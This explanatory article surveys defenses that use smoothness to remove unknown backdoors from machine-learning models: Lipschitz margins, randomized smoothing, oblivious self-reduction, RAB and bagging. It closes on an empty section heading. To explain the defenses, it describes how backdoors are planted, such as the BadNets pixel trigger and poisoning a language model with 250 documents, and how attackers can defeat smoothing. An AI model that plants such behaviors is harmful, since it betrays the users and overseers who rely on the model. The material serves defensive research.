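# Global smoothness as a defense against unknown planted behaviors in AI models

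## Planted behaviors and the idea of removing them without finding them

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a rare word or a phrase. Without it, the model works as its users expect. Backdoors are one kind of planted disposition, a tendency that training or tampering has put into a model and that its users did not ask for and may not know about. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data, running the training, or altering the finished model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

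Many defenses start by looking for the trigger. Global smoothness is an attempt to skip that search. A model is smooth if small changes to its input, measured in some stated way, change its output little or not at all. The defender picks a perturbation class, a set of changes such as all pixel changes below a given size or all edits of up to five words, and makes the model's answers stable under every change in it. A trigger inside the class then stops working, even if nobody learns what it was.

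### How a backdoor gets in, and why tests miss it

A single bright pixel can trigger a planted behavior. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They checked that the bottom right corner is always dark, then copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel in that corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels, for instance labeling a 1 as a 5. Then they retrained an ordinary network on the original images and the altered copies. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the labels, and only the bright pixel distinguishes the 1s labeled "5" from the 1s labeled "1", so the network learns to answer "5" when a 1 has that pixel.

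The unmodified network classified 99.5% of digits correctly. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the bright pixel. The same method worked on photographs of traffic signs. A network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note.

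Those figures are the two standard measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. (*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), calls it "benign accuracy".) Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. An attacker wants both to be high, and a defender wants to lower the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. But someone holding a suspect model can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring attack success requires triggered inputs. Researchers can report the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves.

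Behaviors can be planted in language models in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In a second set of experiments, the trigger switched the output from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of triggered continuations that switched, and clean accuracy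 was the share of untriggered continuations that did not. Strings that only resembled the trigger mostly did not activate the behavior.

Ordinary tests fail because the trigger is so specific that ordinary inputs do not contain it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases. Inspecting the model does not always work either. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that attackers can, in some cases, plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect unless it also breaks standard encryption.

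### Naming the trigger or covering a class

The older strategy is to find the trigger and train it away. Neural Cleanse was the first method to reconstruct triggers, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for every image. If one answer needs an abnormally small change, that change is probably close to the trigger. The defender then adds the change to fresh images, keeps their true labels and retrains the model on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes.

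This kind of search is much harder in language models, which have far more possible outputs, but it has advanced. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that gets a model to repeat memorized training examples and looks for triggers among them. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Other methods remove the planted behavior once the trigger is known. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edit the weights so that the layers stop producing the difference.

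Removal can go wrong even when the trigger is known. One common method trains the model away from the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out that this lowers the score of the attacker's answer and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may start producing a different wrong answer even as the attack success rate falls. They instead pair each clean sentence with a triggered copy ("A cinematic disaster" and "A cinematic disaster cf") and penalize any difference between the model's outputs on the two. This method had higher accuracy on triggered text than the strongest rival method in 30 of 45 settings. They note that it offers no guarantee for every possible trigger, since it trains only on triggers estimated from suspicious examples.

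This is already a kind of smoothness, but for one named change, so the defense covers only what the search found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that existing defenses handle backdoors one at a time and usually need to know the trigger. Standard safety training is not dependable either, since backdoors survived it in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite.

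A defense can cover a whole class of changes to an input x, such as every insertion of a word or every edit of a given size, instead of only the insertion of "cf". Suppose the model gives the same answer to x and to every altered version of x in the class. If the triggered version of x is one of them, it gets the same answer as x, whatever the trigger is.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare removing a planted behavior without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They also give the example of a program that adds two numbers, with wraparound at some fixed limit, but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the total is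 right more often than not. A majority vote over many choices of u makes errors rare, without anyone having to find out which inputs were bad.

### The margin guarantee

For classifiers, a short calculation turns this idea into a proof. Write F(x) for the list of scores that a classifier assigns to its possible answers on input x; the answer it gives is the one with the highest score. The margin m is the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The score vector is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

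‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, make the link to backdoors. A small trigger that flips the answer is a small input change with a large effect, and that suggests a high Lipschitz constant.

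Now let a change δ move the input from x to x + δ. Say the top score changes by a and some rival's score by b. The gap between them was at least m, so it is now at least

m + a − b ≥ m − (|a| + |b|).

Both changes are part of the movement of the whole score vector, so a² + b² cannot exceed (L‖δ‖)². For a given a² + b², the sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two are equal, and then it is √2 times the square root of a² + b². The new gap is therefore at least

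m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < m/(√2 · L). The same holds for every rival, so no change smaller than that can alter the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result and built a training method on it. The distance m/(√2 · L) is a certified radius, a size of change up to which the answer provably stays the same.

With L = 10 and m = 2, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. In the worst case, the top score drops by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1. This moves the score vector by about 1.41, which requires an input change of at least 0.14 when L = 10.

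If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the MNIST trigger, which turns one black corner pixel fully white, moves the image by a distance of 1. That is about seven times the 0.14 covered here. To cover the trigger at the same margin, the defender would have to lower L to about 1.4. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not help, because the margin and L would both grow tenfold. Text has no straight-line distance of this kind, so defenses for language models either count edited words or measure distances between the vectors that represent words inside the model.

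The guarantee is that inputs within a certain radius get the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. If a triggered image lies within the radius of its clean original, a backdoor that worked on the triggered image would also make the model misclassify the clean one, which ordinary tests might catch. An attacker can get around this by making the model wrong on all the inputs in a neighborhood. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a dishonest supplier. In one version, a cheat gets a false return approved by altering the address slightly, say from "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Smoothness of the right kind would block such a small change. In the other version, the model approves every return from a secret list of favored people. Smoothness doesn't prevent this, because the model also gives the wrong answer for slightly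 altered versions of their returns. A test set will rarely include enough of these people for anyone to notice.

### Four places to impose it, and two questions

A defender can impose insensitivity in four places:

- At the input, by taking the majority answer over many randomly altered copies of it.
- In the training data, by arranging the training so that a few added or altered examples cannot change an answer.
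- In the weights, by limiting the Lipschitz constant or cutting out the parts that respond most sharply. Zheng and colleagues do the latter for image networks, and need no data to do it.
- In the hidden states, the vectors that a network computes between input and output, by training it to behave well when something disturbs them or to keep them consistent from one layer to the next.

Which of these a defender can use depends on what they control. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, someone who trains a model on a stranger's dataset can use all four. Someone who downloads a finished model can no longer change its original training, and someone who only has access through a company's interface can do little more than alter the inputs.

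Wherever the defender imposes smoothness, its value as a defense depends on whether the perturbation class contains the trigger and whether the right answer stays the same throughout the class.

The class of edits a model is trained to ignore should be wide enough to include the unknown trigger but narrow enough to exclude edits that should change the answer, and these two requirements conflict. Adding the word "cf" to the review "A cinematic disaster" can trigger a planted behavior, while replacing "disaster" with "triumph" makes the review favorable. Both are one-word edits, so a model that ignores all one-word edits will ignore the trigger but also miss the change in meaning. A narrower class that allows only insertions of meaningless strings avoids this problem, but it leaves out one of the three attacks that Chapagain and colleagues tested, in which the trigger is a rare sentence structure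 and the attacker rewrites the whole text to fit it. Triggers that carry meaning, such as a date, are harder still to handle, since the right answer may depend on them. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if the required radius is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which no trigger can affect but which is useless because it gives the same answer to every input.

Some planted dispositions have no trigger. For example, a model might be trained to favor one company's products whenever products come up. It would not behave better on any clean version of the question, so the disposition is not an input perturbation of any size, and a perfectly smooth model could have it. Crude cases are usually easy to detect. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier attack that made a network misclassify one whole category 99% of the time, which any validation set would reveal. A mild slant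 on a subject that nobody thought to test could go unnoticed for much longer. Of the four places, the training data offers the clearest way to address such a slant, but only if a small number of examples caused it.

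## Averaging a finished model's answers over random inputs

A defender who can only send inputs to a model can still make its answers smoother. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a change to the input this answer is guaranteed to withstand. Their guarantee was designed for adversarial examples, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool an honestly trained model. It is much less useful when someone has tampered with the model.

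### The procedure and its radius

Take a classifier f and an image x, written as a list of pixel values. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds a separate random number to each value, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, so that about two thirds of the numbers lie between −σ and σ. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer f gives most often on x plus noise. Let pA be the probability of that answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at x + δ for every change δ shorter than

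R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. About 90% of draws fall below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This is a margin guarantee much like the one for Lipschitz networks. Averaging over noise makes the probabilities change slowly as x moves, however abruptly f changes. Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so a change δ can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The two cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. This is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone, because f might split the space of images along a flat boundary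 at right angles to δ, in which case the answer changes just beyond R.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image by a distance of about 14, while the radius in the example is 0.64. An attacker's small change makes little difference on top of that much noise.

The defender can't compute pA exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to 1 − pA. If the bound on pA was not above one half, the procedure gave no answer. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the procedure then gave no answer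 for 12% of images.

There is also a cost in accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius at least as large as the one required. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet in 2019, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Required radius | Accuracy with no attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
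| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or changing 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

Even these figures depend on some control over training. An ordinary network was not trained on heavily noisy images and may not recognize them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. Someone who downloads a finished model and smooths it can still compute valid certificates, but the model may misclassify most of the noisy copies or give no clear answer.

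### A certificate for the attacker's answer

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it also holds if f has a backdoor. As with the margin guarantee, the certified answer can be wrong.

Suppose the trigger is a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a dark corner of an image of a digit, which moves the image by a distance of 5. A backdoored model might answer "1" on 90% of the noisy copies of a clean 1, and "5" on 99% of the noisy copies of the same image with the patch. At σ = 0.5, the correct answer on the clean image has a valid certified radius of 0.64, and the wrong answer on the triggered image has a larger one of 1.16, which is also valid.

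Smoothing works better against very small triggers. The one-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues used on digits moves the image by a distance of 1. If the clean image has a certified radius above 1, the triggered image falls within that radius and must get the same answer, so the backdoor fails. At σ = 0.5, a radius above 1 requires the model to give the right answer on about 98% of the noisy copies of the clean image.

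An attacker can break that condition by corrupting the answers in the whole region around a chosen input, as with the secret list of favored taxpayers, so Goldwasser and colleagues do not consider smoothing an effective defense against backdoors. They add that an attacker can defeat it by poisoning the data of an honest training run. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier positive result, that a defender can turn a backdoored model into a clean one by a method like smoothing. The proof covers only models that satisfy a smoothness assumption.

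In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether backdoors that arise from ordinary poisoning create such stable regions. A triggered image lies close to its clean original, so a little noise might instead be enough to restore the right answer. The researchers used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. They planted small patterns in the lower right corner of training images. In some experiments they poisoned 15% of the training data, and in others only about 250 images out of more than 50,000.

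For each test image they ran 250 noisy copies through the network and computed the entropy of the answers,

W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of copies that got answer k. If all copies get the same answer, W is 0. With natural logarithms, a 90–10 split between two answers gives 0.33, and ten equally common answers give 2.3.

W was lower around triggered images than around clean ones, most clearly when the noise was small. Adding a pattern that the network had not trained on did not have this effect. W tended to be lower for triggers that worked more reliably, with a correlation of −0.77 across networks on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 across pairs of network and target answer on Fashion-MNIST. A statistical test on W separated working triggers from untrained patterns almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST (0.5 is chance). The CIFAR-10 networks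 in the trigger experiments were, by design, only about 60% accurate on clean images, which probably made those images look less stable than they would in a good network. But the Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate and gave the same result.

A low W means that pA is close to 1, and the certified radius grows with pA. So a defender who smooths one of these networks should expect larger certified radii for the attacker's answers on triggered images than for the normal answers on clean ones, at least at low noise. This is consistent with the idea that backdoors involve a high Lipschitz constant, because the answer can change steeply between the clean image and the triggered one, then hardly change once the whole trigger is present.

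Unusual stability could instead serve as a warning sign. Grosse and colleagues describe an existing detector that overlays other images on a suspect input and flags a trigger if the answer rarely changes. However, stability doesn't prove that anyone planted a behavior. When Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to construct trigger candidates, their test flagged all of them, including those for clean networks. They also did not try an attacker who deliberately keeps W at normal levels, which a real detector would have to handle.

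In a later test, smoothing failed to stop backdoors that *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) planted in graph neural networks, which classify sets of linked points. On digits converted to graphs, the attack success rate stayed above 90% even when the noise cut clean accuracy from 90% to 60%. The setup favored the attacker, because the noise changed only the numbers attached to the points, while the trigger was an added group of linked points.

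### Triggers spread over the whole image

The radius R measures straight-line distance, which suits a trigger that changes a few pixels a lot. A trigger can also be a faint pattern across the entire image, and then a more natural measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Both measures belong to the family of p-norms,

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p = 2 gives straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest single change, written ‖δ‖∞.

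If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the image moves a straight-line distance of ε√d. A straight-line radius of R therefore covers such a change only if ε is at most R/√d. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. The radius of 0.64 from the earlier example therefore allows a change of only 0.0016 per value, less than half of one brightness step out of 255.

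Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give natural guarantees for other norms. For p above 2, two papers from the following year found severe limits. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. They proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which approaches 1/√d when a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any one pixel value. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Within the family of bell-like distributions for which they proved the tighter bound, changing the shape of the noise can therefore increase the radius by at most a constant factor when d is large.

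*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the noise needed to certify a fixed radius, whatever the noise distribution. When the radius is measured in an ℓp norm with p above 2, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p) in 99% of the pixel values, where d is the number of pixel values. When the radius is measured by the largest change to any single pixel value (ℓ∞), the variance must grow at least linearly with d.

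A certificate for every possible f requires enough noise to hide the attacker's change from every possible f. Consider an f that adds up all d pixel values. A small change of ε in each value shifts the sum by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value partly cancels, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. σ therefore has to be at least about ε√d to hide the shift.

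Researchers often test against changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel value. On the 224-by-224 photograph, changing every value by 8 steps gives a total change with a straight-line length of about 12.2. To certify a change of that length with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the defender would need σ of about 9.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make this worse, because neighboring pixels in a sharper version of a picture largely repeat each other. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise for this reason. Averaging the photograph in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, which offsets the fourfold growth in √d. But a quarter of 9.5 is still more than twice the full range from black to white. The limits also apply only to certificates that must hold for every base classifier. A defender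 who knows more about f than pA and pB might prove a stronger guarantee, though that knowledge is hard to get for an unknown model from an untrusted supplier.

### Querying the model far from the input

Noisy copies of an input stay close to it, so they may all contain the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on other inputs, each of which looks like a random ordinary input, and calculating the answer for the original input from the outputs. An attacker cannot corrupt the model's answers on many ordinary inputs without lowering its accuracy, which the defender can measure.

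This works only for tasks that are randomly self-reducible, meaning that one can compute the answer to any particular input from the answers to random ones. Addition with wraparound is an example. Take again the program that fails on a random 15% of inputs, and let it wrap around at 100, so that 37 + 85 should give 22. If the random number is 61, the three steps are:

- 37 + 61 = 98
- 85 − 61 = 24
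- 98 + 24 = 22, after wraparound

If each call is right 85% of the time, all three are right about 61% of the time. The majority answer over 101 random draws is then wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority answer over 301 draws is wrong well under 0.01% of the time.

The example relies on errors falling in random places, but a backdoor's errors are not random. An attacker could make the program wrong whenever the first number is 37. The call 37 + 61 would then fail, and so would 37 plus any other random number, so repetition would not help. To avoid this, the defender has to hide both numbers. They can draw a second random number, say 20, and ask for 98 + 5 and 61 + 20, where 98 is 37 + 61 and 5 is 85 + 20 after wraparound. Subtracting the second reply from the first gives 3 − 81, which wraps around to 22. Each query is now a pair of uniformly random numbers, so neither reveals the 37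 to the program.

Most prediction tasks have no wraparound. If inputs are lists of n measurements within a bounded region, adding a random list to an input may produce something outside the region, where the model may be inaccurate even if it is accurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for linear functions by working along a line. To find the answer at x*, the defender draws a random point x from the region, follows the line from x* through x to the edge, and picks a second point x′ on that line. Because the true function is linear, its values at x and x′ determine its value at x*, so the defender can calculate the answer at x* from the model's answers at the other two points. Repeating this with new lines and taking the median removes the effect of occasional corrupted answers.

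If the region is a ball of radius 1 centered at x*, choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put it within distance 1/2 of x* half of the time. But that inner ball holds only 1/2ⁿ of the region's volume, about one part in a million for n = 20, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without visibly lowering accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose points farther from x* more often, with probabilities set so that x′ is uniformly distributed over the region overall. Together, x and x′ reveal something about x*, because all three lie on one line, but the model answers each query separately.

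The price is precision. Let r and r′ be the distances of x and x′ from x*. The estimate is

(r′ · f(x) − r · f(x′)) / (r′ − r).

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so r and r′ typically differ by only about 1/n. Dividing by this difference multiplies small errors in the model's answers by about n.

### What the true function has to be like

The theorem for linear functions assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region and that the correct answers are close to some linear function. If the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct value on all but a small share of inputs, the procedure gives an answer within δ of a clean reference value at every input, including those the attacker chose, except with negligible probability. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the defender needs no labeled examples, whereas learning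 a linear function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. But the accuracy requirement is strict. With 1,000 measurements per house (n = 1,000), a defender who wants prices correct to within $1,000 needs a model that is usually correct to within 5 cents. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version of the procedure loses less precision and gives answers that are correct on average.

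For polynomials of degree k, the defender queries k + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. The number of queries still does not depend on n, but small errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ.

Goldwasser and colleagues' third construction produces an entire clean model. It applies when the inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1, and all such lists are equally likely. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of products of its entries, such as 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂x₃. The theorem assumes that the true function is close to one whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ, such as a shallow decision tree. If that function and the suspect model each have a mean squared error of at most τ²/36 on the true labels, then each of the model's weights differs from the function's by at most τ/3. Products that belong in the sum therefore have weights of size at least 2τ/3 in the suspect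 model, and all others have weights of size at most τ/3. A known search algorithm finds the products with large weights by querying the model. The defender then discards the model and estimates new weights for those products from labeled examples, so the attacker has no influence over the new weights.

In all three cases, the defender can check the model's accuracy with a few random labeled examples, but generally has to assume the form of the true function without verifying it. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if the correct answers follow no pattern, the model's answers at other inputs contain no information about the correct answer at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the defender then does essentially no better than by training a new model.

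Christiano and colleagues find a related limit in a different setting. Their defender sees the model's full description and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. Even with this restriction on the attacker, no efficient defender can succeed against all programs of moderate size, under certain cryptographic assumptions. But for small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, they give a defense that takes no longer than running the tree once.

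Language fits these assumptions poorly. Real prompts are far from uniformly distributed over all strings of words, and a uniformly random string is gibberish on which nobody has measured the model's accuracy. The defender could draw random real reviews instead, but nobody knows a rule for calculating whether "A cinematic disaster" is favorable from the model's verdicts on two unrelated reviews. A prompt that asks for the sum of two numbers is an exception, because the defender can split the numbers as above and write new prompts without the original wording. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for broader families of functions that occur in real data.

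## Adding noise to the training data

Smoothing a finished model can certify the attacker's answer, because the backdoor is already in the function that the defender averages. A defender who also trains the model can add noise earlier, to the training data. Training takes a dataset D and produces a classifier, which takes an input x and produces an answer. Together they form one function f(D, x), and a poisoned dataset is an altered input to that function. The defender can therefore make many randomly altered copies of the dataset, as randomized smoothing does with an image, train a model on each copy and take the majority answer. The proof for smoothing holds for any f, however complicated the training is.

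Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) tried this in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, using only 100 training images of 1s and 7s from MNIST, with every pixel set to black or white. They made 10,000 copies of this dataset and flipped each pixel and label with probability 0.1, which changes about 78 of the 784 pixels in an image and about 10 of the 100 labels. They trained a small network on each copy and flipped the test image's pixels with the same probability before each network classified it. The certified radius is measured in total changes by the attacker, counting altered pixels in the training images, altered labels, and altered pixels in the test image.

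For 36% of 1,000 test images, the smoothed classifier's prediction was correct and certified against any two changes. A two-change certificate doesn't cover even a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger and a single poisoned image if the attacker also relabels that image. Such an attack takes three changes: a pixel in the training image, its label, and the same pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues concluded that the method was feasible in theory but that existing forms of smoothing had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

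### RAB, step by step

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added Gaussian noise to the images, left the labels alone and aimed for a narrower guarantee. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take the training set, which may contain poisoned images, and add separate Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of every image.
2. Train a model on the noisy images.
3. Compute a hash of the trained model's file, a number that depends on the whole file but looks random. Use it as the seed for generating one noise image, and store that image with the model.
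4. Repeat these steps to get 1,000 models (200 for ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet).
5. To classify a test image, add each model's stored noise to it, run all the models and count their answers.
6. Calculate a certified radius from the counts. If it is smaller than the trigger one wants to guard against, give no answer.

Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so the test image needs noise as well, but drawing that noise independently would weaken the bound. The hash avoids this by fixing the noise for each model. The noise is then part of how the model turns an image into an answer, and the proof applies unchanged. In a test with σ = 0.2, adding this noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNette from about 20% to about 80% at small radii.

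### The same answer as without the patterns

RAB guarantees that, if the attacker's pattern is small enough, the smoothed classifier gives a test image the same answer whether or not r of the training images contain the pattern. The two training sets are otherwise identical, including any false labels the attacker gave those r images. The test image is also the same in both cases, and it may contain the trigger.

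The attacker therefore gains nothing by putting the pattern into the training images, but the classifier's answer can still be wrong. Suppose an attacker adds a faint dot to 40 images of 1s and labels them "5". The comparison set still contains 40 ordinary 1s labeled "5". If those are enough to make the classifier mistake 1s for 5s, the certificate guarantees the wrong answer. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that RAB does not defend against attacks that only flip labels. A trigger could also fool a model trained without it, as adversarial examples do, and the guarantee would still hold.

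The certified radius follows from the test-time formula. Put all the training images end to end, so that the dataset is one long list of pixel values. Adding a pattern δ to r of the images moves this list by a distance of √r · ‖δ‖, because squared distances add up. The test-time formula limits how far the list may move, and dividing by √r gives the limit for the pattern itself:

R = (σ/(2√r)) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

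With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 for one poisoned image, 0.20 for ten and 0.064 for a hundred. A trigger of size 0.1 is within the radius only if the attacker poisons at most 41 images. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used has size 1, so it is outside the radius even if the attacker poisons only one image. Grosse and colleagues planted some of their backdoors with about 250 images. To cover a trigger of size 1 in that many images, with the same pA and pB, the defender would need σ of about 12, which is 12 times the difference between black and white and too much noise for any model to learn from the images.

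Weber and colleagues tested three triggers of size 0.1: a single pixel, a group of four pixels and a faint noise pattern over the whole image. They fine-tuned pretrained models on a small part of each dataset (0.1% for MNIST and CIFAR-10). The ranges below cover the three triggers. The last two columns count only test images on which the trigger had fooled an ordinarily trained model, so such a model would score 0%.

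| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images RAB got right | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

RAB lowers clean accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points, but it still got most of the triggered images wrong, even though the triggers were very faint. Weber and colleagues also tested three existing filters that look for poisoned training images and delete them. The best filter for each trigger got 57–64% of the triggered images right on MNIST and 46–54% on ImageNette, better than RAB. On CIFAR-10, no filter got above 32%. The filters come with no guarantee, so a new attack might evade them.

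### Leaving most of the poison out

RAB's formula contains √r because every model trains on every poisoned image. Bagging, a much older technique, avoids this by training each model on a small random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives the guarantee that bagging provides.

Suppose r of n training examples are poisoned, and each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The probability that a sample contains no poisoned example is (1 − r/n)ᵏ. For MNIST, with n = 60,000, k = 100 and r = 100, this is about 85%. The other 15% of the models could say anything. At worst, they all switch from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice 15 percentage points. For an attacker who alters existing examples, the answer therefore stays the same if

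pA − pB > 2(1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ),

apart from a tiny rounding term. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this holds for up to 305 poisoned images. The attacker may change those images and their labels in any way, so a large trigger is no harder to cover than a faint one.

With k = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 arbitrarily poisoned training examples. On the 1s and 7s alone, they certified 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples. Two earlier approaches, one of them an adaptation of Wang and colleagues' method, certified none.

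The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. A larger k makes the models more accurate when there is no attack, but more of them train on a poisoned example, and certified accuracy falls faster as r grows. A hundred images are enough for a model to learn digits reasonably well, but not to tell cats from dogs. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues got much better results by building each model on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They assumed nobody had poisoned that network. If someone had, every model would inherit the backdoor and the vote would not remove it.

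*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets exact certificates by splitting the data into separate parts and training one model on each, so a poisoned example can affect only one vote.

These guarantees don't depend on there being a trigger, so they would also cover a slant toward one company's products, as long as the slant came from a few training examples and the model's task is to choose among fixed answers.

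Bagging also gives some protection against backdoors. A certificate computed for a triggered test image guarantees that the image gets the same answer as it would if the model had been trained on clean data, even if the poisoned data includes false labels. This is more than RAB offers. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the triggered image gets the same answer as its clean original, and a defender who has only the clean original cannot compute the certificate in advance.

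### Adding noise to the samples

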